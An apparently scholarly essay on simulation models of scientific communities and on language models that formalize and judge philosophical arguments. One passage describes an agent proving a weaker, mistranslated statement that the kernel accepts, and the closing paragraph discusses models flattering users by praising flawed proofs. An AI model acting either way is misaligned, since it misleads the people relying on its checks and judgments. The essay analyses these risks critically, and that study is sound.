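| 2 | 0.320 | 0.568 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.469 | 0.602 | 0.469 |

All three then approach 0.8. Without Jon's inspections, he and Ida would have stayed at 0.2 and Kim at 0.6. But if Jon's α were 0.8, he would jump to 0.68 in the first step, too far from Ida to influence her, and she would stay at 0.2 permanently. The group can therefore do worse if its only investigator learns faster.

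Hegselmann and Krause proved that a single truth seeker can lead everyone to the truth under certain conditions, and that if everyone feels some pull toward the truth, however weak, the whole group reaches it under rather weak conditions. For groups that also contain agents with no pull, they only conjectured, based on many simulations, that the truth seekers would still reach the truth. Kurz and Rambau (2014) proved this conjecture in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* and showed that several similar-looking claims are false. A truth seeker can come arbitrarily close to the truth and then drift away for a while, because an agent on the far side has come close enough to influence it. Stopping a simulation too early could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

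*Bounded Confidence Revisited* (Hegselmann, 2023) reports that the model's behaviour changes in "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic" ways as agents become more open-minded, that is, as ε grows, and that a group that reaches consensus at one value of ε may fail to do so at a larger one. The 2002 analysis had suggested that these changes were smooth.

An example with seven agents shows how greater openness can prevent consensus. Four agents start at 0 and the others at 0.1, 0.42 and 0.81, with no pull towards the truth. If ε is 0.40, they all agree after four steps. If ε is 0.42, the agent at 0.42 is influenced by the four at 0 from the start and moves to 0.19. The last agent moves to 0.615, which is 0.425 away and therefore out of range, and she never influences the others again. The larger ε pulled away the one agent who connected her to the rest. Very large groups, however, always reach consensus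 if everyone has the same ε and it is above about 0.2, according to *When open mindedness hinders consensus* (2020).

Rounding also causes problems. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.8 − 0.6 comes out slightly larger than 0.2, so when ε is 0.2, agents with opinions of 0.6 and 0.8 ignore each other when they should not. Hegselmann found a way to list every value of ε that makes a difference for a given starting position, but it requires exact fractions.

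### Two treatments and a network

In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study how much scientists should tell each other. In the model, scientists choose between an old treatment that everyone knows works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each prescribes whichever she thinks is better, so only those who favour the new treatment produce evidence about it.

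In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman gives an example with four researchers, whose credences that a new treatment is better than the old one are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The last two try the new treatment. It is better, but both get a discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes's rule, each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6. If everyone hears both results, the credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four then use the old treatment, which produces no further evidence that could change their minds. If the fourth researcher had known only her own result, her credence would have been 0.56 and she would have continued with the new treatment.

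In the simulations, the new treatment succeeds with probability 0.5 + δ, and the agents know that the probability is either that or 0.5 − δ. After k successes in n trials, an agent updates her odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + δ) / (0.5 − δ))^(2k − n)

Each agent updates her credence on the results of her own trials and those of everyone she is connected to. Zollman compared three networks. In the cycle, the agents form a ring and each is connected only to her two neighbours. The wheel is a cycle with one agent connected to everybody, and in the complete network all agents are connected to each other. A run ends when all agents use the old treatment or all have a credence above 0.9999 that the new one is better.

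Agents found the better treatment most often in the cycle and least often in the complete network. With ten agents and δ = 0.001, the chance of success is about 0.97 in the cycle and 0.89 in the complete network. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six agents, and again the sparser ones were more reliable but slower. Agents who overrate a bad new treatment keep testing it and so correct their mistake, but if they all underrate a good one, they stop testing it and never find out. In a complete network, one unlucky round can cause this because everyone sees the results at once.

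### How far the effect extends

Zollman wrote that the order of the three networks stays the same however large the difference between the treatments. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, checked this with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. For ten agents with 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage of the cycle soon disappears. The middle column below, calculated from the binomial distribution, suggests why:

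| Success rate of the new treatment | Chance that one agent's round has fewer than 500 successes | Advantage of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | about 8 points |
| 0.51 | 25% | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | none |

At 0.501, an agent's results are misleading almost half the time, so it helps to limit how widely they are shared. At 0.525, they are seldom misleading, and the combined results of ten agents hardly ever are.

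Sparse communication also helps larger groups less. With 100 agents and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs, in an average of 20 rounds, while the cycle succeeded in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Sparse networks had a greater advantage in accuracy when batches of data were smaller. Rosenstock and her colleagues never saw this advantage reverse, so Zollman's ordering may hold everywhere by margins too small to detect. They conclude that sparse communication helps only when a problem is hard, whether because the group is small, the data are few or the options are nearly equal.

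A defender of Zollman could say that these are the cases that matter, since scientists settle easy questions quickly however they communicate. This defence works better if the trials stand for experiments that test a theory, as Zollman allows, because a tiny difference in the data can separate an important truth from a falsehood. If the model is about treatments, the effect is largest where a mistake does the least harm. At 0.501, a community that chooses the worse treatment has one fewer success per thousand patients.

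Even then, a community can prevent premature agreement while letting everyone use all the evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it could have some members keep testing the less promising option, or demand more data before anyone abandons it. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman had already found that when agents try the other option often enough at random, the complete network does better than the cycle.

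Researchers have since varied the model further. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports that agents who discount their neighbours' evidence take longer to reach the truth. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) finds that unlimited exchange of information can harm even groups of Bayesians. Zollman (2025), reviewing the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, no longer offers a general rule. He writes that there is no unequivocal answer to whether more connections are good or bad, and that the value of diversity "depends critically on the difficulty of the problem".

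### The scientists who stood still

Zollman's agents choose between two options, but scientists usually have many. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represented a research topic as a landscape. Each point is an approach, a combination of questions, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories, and its height is the significance of what scientists would discover with it. The landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 patches that wraps around at the edges, with two hills on a flat plain of zero significance. Agents start on the plain and know only what they and others have explored.

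Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon compared three ways of searching. Controls ignore everyone else and try to climb. Followers prefer approaches that others have already tried, and mavericks avoid them. They reported that groups of followers did worse than controls and that groups of mavericks "vastly outperform" both. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of mavericks and followers is ideal in many areas of research.

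Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, noticed that the controls were suspiciously slow. They compared the published figures with two strategies that take almost no intelligence. One kind of agent walks in a straight line forever and never tries to climb. The other wanders at random on the plain and goes uphill when it reaches a hill. All groups had ten members:

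| Strategy | Groups that found both peaks | Mean number of steps | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, as published in 2009 | 95% | 6,075 | 2,553 |
| Straight line | 99.8% | 1,855 | 1,430 |
| Random walk | 98.9% | 249 | 141 |

The random walkers had an advantage on the hills, because they could sense which way was uphill, while the controls had to find out by trial and error. But that advantage could hardly explain why the controls took 24 times as long.

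The explanation was that the program did not follow the rule described in the article. According to the article, a control begins every cycle by moving one patch forward. If the new patch is more significant than the last, she takes another step. If it is equally significant, she has a 2% chance of moving in a random direction and otherwise stops until the next cycle. On the plain she should therefore walk in long straight lines. The code left out the opening step and tested whether the current patch was *at least as* significant as the previous one (≥). This is always true on flat ground, so controls on the plain stood still 98% of the time and otherwise moved in a random direction.

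Mavericks had therefore been competing against scientists who hardly moved. Alexander and colleagues also found an error in the followers' code, and attribute most of the apparent benefit of diversity to these mistakes. They reject Weisberg and Muldoon's main conclusions about divided labour, and show that groups whose members all search in the same way sometimes do better than mixed groups. They still think that scientists should divide their labour for ordinary reasons, such as differences in talent and the waste of duplicated work, but argue that this model doesn't supply a further reason.

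Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argues that the suggestion that everyone should be an explorer results from implausible modelling choices. Her own landscape model shows a benefit from combining explorers with followers, subject to one restriction.

### What open code makes checkable

Alexander and his colleagues could find the missing step because Weisberg and Muldoon had shared their code with them. Other readers may have more difficulty, since an online catalogue of simulation models has an entry for Weisberg's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* but lists no code. Rosenstock and colleagues published their Python program and its recorded results with their article, so anyone can vary the settings that they did not.

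Rerunning a program is not enough to find this kind of error, since the 2009 code would have produced the same slow controls every time. Other people found it by writing their own program, getting very different numbers, and then comparing the original code with the article. Readers could not have determined the rule from the article alone, because its nested conditions can be read in several ways.

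Code, like formulas, may not match the prose it is meant to represent. The mismatch is harder to notice in a simulation because a program with a mistake usually still produces plausible numbers.

### Possibility, explanation and advice

A correct program may still model agents who are nothing like scientists. How much this matters depends on what the simulation is supposed to support. Zollman's runs are good evidence against the claim that sharing more evidence always makes a group more reliable, even if they don't resemble any real laboratory, because one kind of rational agent for whom the claim fails is enough. The case of the four researchers shows how sharing can do harm, and the simulations show that, over thousands of runs, this harm can outweigh the good that sharing does on other occasions.

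Explaining why a real community polarized is harder than showing how polarization could arise. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, people split into camps because they ignore opinions far from their own. In Robert Axelrod's model they split because they imitate people who resemble them, and in Erik Olsson's Laputa framework because they try to learn whom to trust. Zollman's review treats such results as some evidence that social dynamics may be more to blame for polarization than individual psychology. The models show that polarization needn't come from irrational individuals. But if several mechanisms can each produce polarization, a simulation that produces it gives little reason to think its own mechanism is the one at work in a particular country.

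In one much-tested model, people privately draw marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it contains more red or more blue ones. Suppose you draw two blue marbles and one red, but the first three people all say "red". The first must have drawn at least two red marbles, which already cancels out your evidence, and the second announcement tips the balance a little further towards red. So you say "red" too, and everyone after you reasons in the same way. The model predicts that groups of rational people will sometimes agree on the wrong colour. In experiments, groups do waste information much as predicted, though individuals do not reason exactly as the model assumes.

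The evidence on networks is more mixed. Several experiments in which people searched a landscape found that limiting communication can help, and in one it seemed to help most with harder searches. In another experiment, people in a sparser network made more accurate estimates than people in a complete one, which contradicts models in which people simply average their neighbours' opinions. Zollman adds that many predictions about whole groups remain untested. He also gives a good reason to use models anyway, which is that nobody can rearrange the connections of ten thousand people or temporarily remove their biases.

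Philosophers disagree most about whether these models can support advice to real scientists. Zollman wrote in his first paper that "when we want accuracy above all else", we should prefer communities of more isolated people, and *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* notes that philosophers have based recommendations on results like these. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest a more modest role for such models, which is to provide a "how-potentially" story that draws attention to something that might occur in real communities and so deserves further study. They think a result deserves more confidence if it is robust, meaning that it still holds when the model's numbers and structure change, because the conditions for it are then more likely to hold somewhere. Their example is Zollman's later finding that a community needs a diversity of opinion for a while before it settles.

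Other philosophers of science, among them Nancy Cartwright, deny that robustness can support a model's results. One reason for doubt is that a family of models may share a false assumption, which varying the other assumptions will never reveal. For example, Zollman's agents all report their findings honestly, however many patients or scientists the model includes. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added agents who only want to win others over to their view, as a drug company might, and the more connected networks then did better. If their model better describes a field with industry funding, a committee that followed the original advice there would have made matters worse. Robustness checks are still useful, but they cover only the assumptions that someone thinks to vary.

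Recent models relax other assumptions. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), the network forms during the simulation, as the program adds a link whenever one scientist adopts all or part of another's theory. *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026) replaces the simple agents with language models and examines whether their communication structure helps them find scientific laws. These agents can do far more than average numbers or climb hills, but nobody wrote the rules by which they change their minds, so critics cannot check the code for those rules for errors such as a misplaced ≥.

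## Language models as formalizers and judges of arguments

Provers, model finders and solvers need somebody to write formulas for them first. A **language model**, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can start from ordinary English and reply in English, Isabelle code or Lean code. It can therefore attempt all four tasks, including turning prose into formulas and judging premises, which the other programs leave to people. Mistakes in those two tasks are harder to catch, because a kernel can check a proof but nothing similar exists for checking a translation or an opinion about an objection.

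### Claude's part in the work on Gödel

In July 2026 Benzmüller gave a talk in Berlin about the questions he and Scott had left open, and suggested that current AI systems might help to settle them. Proofs answering the questions about S4 followed within a day. He did not circulate the proofs because they seemed to depend on nominals, which are propositions true at exactly one world and which modal logic cannot express. His article examines whether the proofs do depend on them.

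Benzmüller worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to develop the Lean version, the program that looks for nominals, and parts of the Isabelle files. Claude also helped him draft the text. Björn Lindheim then used agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 to work on the remaining open questions. An agent is a language model that can run other programs and act on the results. Within days, the agents settled three further points. One was whether the sentence about maximally specific propositions, which the embedding proves too easily, can be false while Gödel's axioms are true. The agents changed Benzmüller's coin-toss model so that each world is accessible only from itself. In the changed model, the axioms hold with Scott's repaired definition of essence, and the sentence is still false.

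A kernel checks these proofs regardless of who wrote them, so nobody has to trust Claude about them. But a person had to explain in words what the program that looks for nominals should do, and no kernel can check whether it flags the right terms. An early version searched for forbidden patterns and missed eight terms it should have caught. Reviewers pointed these out and supplied test cases, and the program now accepts only constructions on a fixed list. Benzmüller corrected it several times, five of them because of an outside reader's reviews and one because of a reader's proof. Before each audit of Isabelle files, the program has to flag 45 sample terms and accept 43 others, and a single wrong verdict makes the run fail.

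AI systems have done far more in mathematics. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, reports that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open problems, each taking about three hours of computing on average. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found them "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", but thought there was a lot to learn from them. Bad prose matters less in mathematics because a proof settles the question however it reads. The open questions about Gödel's argument also called for a proof or a countermodel, which is rare in philosophy. Even so, the first proofs relied on a conjunction of no properties, and Benzmüller had to decide whether Gödel would have allowed that.

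### A verified proof of the wrong statement

In **automatic formalization**, a program translates informal definitions, claims and proofs into a proof assistant's language. An agent reads the source and writes formal definitions, a theorem and an attempted proof. It runs the proof assistant, reads the error messages and revises the file until the kernel accepts it. A person then checks whether the definitions and the theorem match the source.

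Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026), in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, tried this on a problem about Isabelle itself. When Isabelle prints a formula, it leaves out most of the labels that give the types of expressions, but it sometimes left out labels it needed to read the formula back correctly. The researchers wanted to define correct printing and prove that a simplified version of the printing algorithm achieves it. A person and an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 each independently wrote definitions and proofs on paper, and a second agent translated both sets into Isabelle. A person then noticed that a core part of the agent's version could be reduced to a standard problem, and the agent confirmed this and updated the formalization. This process produced three Isabelle formalizations after a few reviews, and the researchers wrote no Isabelle code themselves.

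They are experts on types and could tell whether the definitions were right. The printed formula must determine the original and contain no superfluous label. If an agent had left out the second requirement, a program that prints every label would have counted as correct, and the kernel would have accepted the proof of a useless theorem.

Philosophical statements offer many chances for such slips. With A(x) for "x is an act" and F(x) for "x is free", "some acts are free" should become

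∃x (A(x) ∧ F(x))

Beginners in logic often mistranslate "some acts are free" as ∃x (A(x) → F(x)). A conditional with a false if-clause is true, and a stone is not an act, so a single stone makes this formula true. An agent that made the same mistake could prove the formula without showing that any act is free. Lean would accept the file, and the list of axioms would show nothing unusual.

The loop can even make such errors more likely. An agent that cannot prove the right statement may still prove a weaker one, and the error messages give it no reason to prefer the right one. A reader can guard against this by checking what else the formula allows. For example, a model finder would confirm that the bad formula is true in a world that contains only a stone. A language model could propose such test cases, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to think of themselves, but it may miss the same ambiguity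 in the test that it missed in the translation.

### How often models get the structure right

Measuring errors in formalization requires examples with a known right answer. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate them. Its arguments are defeasible, so new information can overturn their conclusions. For example, if Tweety is a bird, we presume that Tweety flies, but we drop that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. An opponent can attack a premise, the conclusion, or the step from premise to conclusion.

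One of the benchmark's twelve tasks is to turn a description in controlled English into a formal theory. A separate program computes which claims the theory supports, and the answer passes if it supports the same claims as the intended theory. The test therefore compares what follows from the formulas and ignores how they are written, much as Peregrin and Svoboda recommend. The other tasks include finding out why a claim fails and changing a theory so that a given claim succeeds.

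Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on 1,440 problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completely solved 45% of them, including 57.5% at the five simplest levels and 35% at the five most complex. Many models did better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, rose from 31.5% to 39.3%, and Gemma 4 31B from 14.4% to 27.3%. These figures cover all twelve tasks. The researchers also report that a model can be good at formalization and still be unreliable at working out which arguments defeat which.

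The benchmark leaves out Claude and OpenAI's strongest models, which would probably do better, but its English is also much easier to formalize than a philosopher's. A program generates each problem from a theory, so the answer can be compared with that theory. Lowe never wrote down formulas for his ontological argument, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found seven ways to formalize it. Experts have to agree on which formalizations are acceptable before anyone can report an error rate for arguments like his.

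### Rating objections instead of conclusions

The same problem is worse for premises, because nobody has a list of the true answers in ethics or metaphysics. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) respond by rating objections, because they think people can often agree on how good an objection is while disagreeing about the view it attacks. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being. Bob might object that it has repellent implications in trolley cases, or that it fails if the universe contains infinite well-being. Alice can accept that the first objection is more central to her view, and that the second is harder to dispute but irrelevant if she is talking only about finite cases.

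The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on topics such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other people rated some. The rubric has seven items, each scored from 0 to 1, and one of the dataset's examples shows how they work. Its target is an argument that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is":

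1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique says that the argument is valid but does not get from "is" to "ought", because premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three people rated it, and so did Claude Opus 4:

| Item | What it measures | Human ratings | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
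| Centrality | how important the attacked point is to the text | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | how successful the attack on that point is | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | how much of what the critique says is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | how unambiguous it is after careful reading | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | how much of it is irrelevant | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | whether it sticks to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
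| Overall | | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The critique fails because premise 1 only reports what somebody believes and could be true even if nobody had any obligations. Claude Opus 4 identified the premise as a description of a belief but still judged that it contains a hidden "ought". The same three people gave overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1 to another critique, which treats premise 2 as the normative one.

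Formulas make the difference easy to see. Let B(p) mean "Aunt Dahlia believes p" and O(m) mean "Bertie ought to marry Madeline". The premises are (1) B(O(m)) and (2) ∀p (B(p) → p), and the conclusion is O(m). A model finder returns a case in which B(O(m)) is true and O(m) is false, so premise 1 alone does not imply the obligation. Replacing p with O(m) in premise 2 gives B(O(m)) → O(m), the claim that Bertie has this obligation if his aunt thinks so. A language model that had written out these formulas would have had a good chance of avoiding the mistake.

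They do not prove the second critique right, however. If Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs, premise 2 would be a purely factual claim. Whether the premise counts as an "is" or an "ought" depends on how one defines the two, and a philosopher with a different definition could score that critique lower than the three raters did.

### Do the raters agree?

The researchers measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings, where 0 means perfect agreement. On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other raters also came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did.

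Four people then rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They spent seven to eight hours discussing the results, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Their ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's differed by 0.169. This comparison favours the people somewhat, because their own opinions shaped the average.

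Only three large disagreements remained after discussion. They were about how to interpret a text, whether an imagined case was convincing, and whether the text had already taken the objection into account. In another case, raters agreed on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views on its conclusion, as the method requires. But discussion among colleagues can also spread mistakes, so the agreement is better evidence that the rubric is clear than that the ratings are correct.

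The ratings still depend partly on judging premises. One text argues that choosing to have a deaf child by IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it is bad for some particular person, since a child who would otherwise never have existed may be no worse off. Many people find that view plausible, but it faces well-known objections. A rater who considers these objections will score the critique lower than one who does not, and the raters did not always agree on how much to take them into account.

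### Which models did best

For the main ranking, Cooper and colleagues compared pairs of critiques of the same text. When a model prefers the critique that Cooper rated lower, it incurs a penalty equal to the difference between her two overall ratings. It therefore loses little by reversing two critiques that she rated 0.45 and 0.43. Some of the results were:

| Model | Average penalty |
|---|---|
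| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random choice | 0.173 |

GPT-5's penalty is a little less than half that of random choice. The margins of error are about 0.02, so the order of the top few models is uncertain, but newer and larger models generally did better. Part of this success may come from superficial clues. Most model-written critiques are weak, and the researchers' long critiques are nearly always strong, so a model could score well by recognizing style.

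Extended reasoning made little difference. The researchers compared ten pairs of identical or closely related models, with one model in each pair using extended reasoning and the other not. The penalty was lower with reasoning in six pairs, higher in three and equal in one, and the differences were mostly small. Their best guess is that developers train extended reasoning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over. The gains in *ArgGYM*, where a program can also check the answers, fit this explanation. So does the rise in a small Qwen model's success on new problems, from 20.4% to 53.3%, after training on that benchmark. One could also train a model on Cooper's ratings, but it would learn to agree with her, and whether that made it a better philosopher would depend on how good her ratings are.

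The newest models in the ranking date from August 2025. A later paper, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), concludes that models identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. It also describes more sceptical work, including the MoReBench benchmark, in which researchers compared models' reasoning with human rubrics and found it still limited. The disagreement may come partly from how researchers ask the questions, since the 2026 paper reports that even some smaller models did well under better conditions. Cooper and colleagues likewise found that showing models a few worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes.

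### When philosophers do not know who wrote the text

People's opinions of AI philosophy depend partly on whether they know they are reading it. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes Yibo Meng and colleagues' three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars. Interviews showed the scholars becoming more familiar with AI and more willing to acknowledge its formal competence, but also drawing sharper boundaries around what they considered genuine philosophy. They said AI lacked understanding, a body and responsibility. When they rated anonymous answers, however, they credited the AI's answers with a kind of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers.

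The participants may have changed their standards so that the model would still fall short, or the study may have made them think harder about what they value in philosophy, or both. The blind ratings do not refute their view, because someone can consistently hold that a text is original and that its author understood nothing, just as a parrot might utter a sentence nobody has heard before. But the ratings do count against the claim that the lack of understanding shows in the text.

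A larger test, the AI Philosophy Competition organized by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, is under way. It invited essays written mainly by AI, with some human guidance allowed. Entrants could submit up to three essays by the end of October 2026 and had to explain how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Branden Fitelson, and the organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. A good winning essay would show what people can get from these systems with effort and selection. The entrants' explanations may be more informative than the prizes, because they could show whether the ideas came from the model or the person guiding it.

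### Pensatura

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, a system meant to produce philosophy continuously. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) calls the goal "philosophy on demand", meaning judgments good and quick enough to inform important decisions. In his example, an AI research system has helped to write the tests that it must pass, and the laboratory has to decide how much the system may do on its own. Pensatura splits a question into tasks for language models, which look for sources, develop arguments, examine objections and assemble an answer. It keeps the arguments so that later inquiries can use or challenge them.

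Each stored argument lists its premises and includes a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. The argument about Aunt Dahlia shows why this is useful. Its author uses it as evidence in a larger argument:

- The premises about Aunt Dahlia are purely descriptive.
- The conclusion about Bertie is normative.
- The conclusion follows from the premises.
- So one can derive an "ought" from an "is".

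Lean can check the third line but not the first, which is the one both critiques target. Recording the lines separately makes it clear that proving the third again would not answer the critiques. Support claims can also be weaker than "the conclusion follows". If the premises only make the conclusion probable, an objector can accept all of them and still dispute the support claim. For such arguments, Pensatura has what its makers call machinery for probabilistic assessment.

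The system also stores rival interpretations of a source and separates what an author argued from later improvements. This would have helped with Lowe's argument, where the last versions were the researchers' own. But as the record grows, an early misreading can affect every answer that builds on it. Explicit links between arguments make those answers traceable, but only after somebody has noticed the mistake.

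Clay and Ontiveros describe a working prototype that includes all these features and for now covers philosophical questions about AI research. Clay says it already processes about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day and expects this to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. These figures measure the amount of processing, not the quality of the results. Clay calls the prototype more impressive than he had ever imagined, but others don't yet have a settled standard for judging it, because he is still asking philosophers to help decide what would count as success.

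### Should AI systems drive philosophy?

In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research, and welcomes this. Philosophical questions depend on one another across fields. An answer in metaphysics may rest on claims about language, knowledge or physics, and no person can follow all these connections. AI agents can search thousands of publications, formalize the theories they find and look for counterexamples. He argues that this work does not require much cleverer models, because modest inventiveness is enough and clumsy prose does not matter. More computing power would produce more counterexamples, so philosophy would come to depend on capital, as laboratory science does.

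Strohmaier finds decision theory, axiomatic metaphysics and formal epistemology most promising, because programs can check results there. In other fields, he hopes AI systems will at least show which positions can reach a rational equilibrium. Simulations of reflective equilibrium suggest that many positions would qualify, and that which ones do would depend on the weights chosen. His plan also relies on accurate formalization, since a counterexample to a mistranslated theory doesn't refute the original. If agents formalize thousands of theories, people could read only a small sample of the translations.

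Strohmaier acknowledges that there are no well-documented cases of AI systems solving philosophical problems. The work on Gödel's ontological argument comes close, if it is a philosophical question whether, in the modal logic S4, God's possible existence implies God's necessary existence. Sceptics can reply that this was a logical question about axioms that people had already written down. They also complain that AI-written papers dwell on minor technical points and seldom contain an idea worth discussing. Strohmaier agrees that models struggle to produce innovative insights, but thinks that testing existing theories on a large scale does not require such insights.

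Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) raises an objection that does not depend on how good the models are. Readers have to decide which arguments deserve their time before they can assess them, and they have more reason to take an article seriously if a respected colleague chose every word than if she only approved what a model wrote. This objection has little force against a Lean proof, which a reader can check without knowing anything about the author, but considerable force against ordinary philosophical prose. Journals used to help by selecting what was worth reading. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that some journals have been flooded with AI-generated submissions and that some referee reports are also AI-written, which makes publication weaker evidence of expert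 approval.

Widespread use of the same few models could also make philosophers' mistakes more alike. In Zollman's simulations, groups sometimes settled on the wrong answer because everyone saw the same misleading results at once. A popular model could have a similar effect by giving thousands of people the same weak objection, so the models' own leanings matter. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave various models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a questionnaire about philosophers' views. Such surveys can reveal shared leanings but do not measure how well a model can defend or criticize a view.

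In his introduction to Clay's post, Justin Weinberg doubts that philosophy is mainly about getting answers and worries about a drive towards "philosophical efficiency". A laboratory with a deadline for a decision does need an answer, and a bad one may do harm. But people also study arguments about free will or God to work out what they themselves think, and a system that does the thinking for them does not serve that purpose.

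The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between being able to do philosophy and being disposed to do it well. For example, a model may be able to find the false premise in a user's proof of God's existence but praise the proof anyway, because its developers trained it on the reactions of people who like praise. Cooper and colleagues considered this danger, and also the danger that safety training might make models reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. Their ranking gives some reassurance, since the more capable models were generally the better judges. But they asked models to rate other people's critiques of other people's texts, so there was nobody to please. To test the disposition, one could give a model the same weak critique twice, once as the user's own work and once as an opponent's, and compare the scores.
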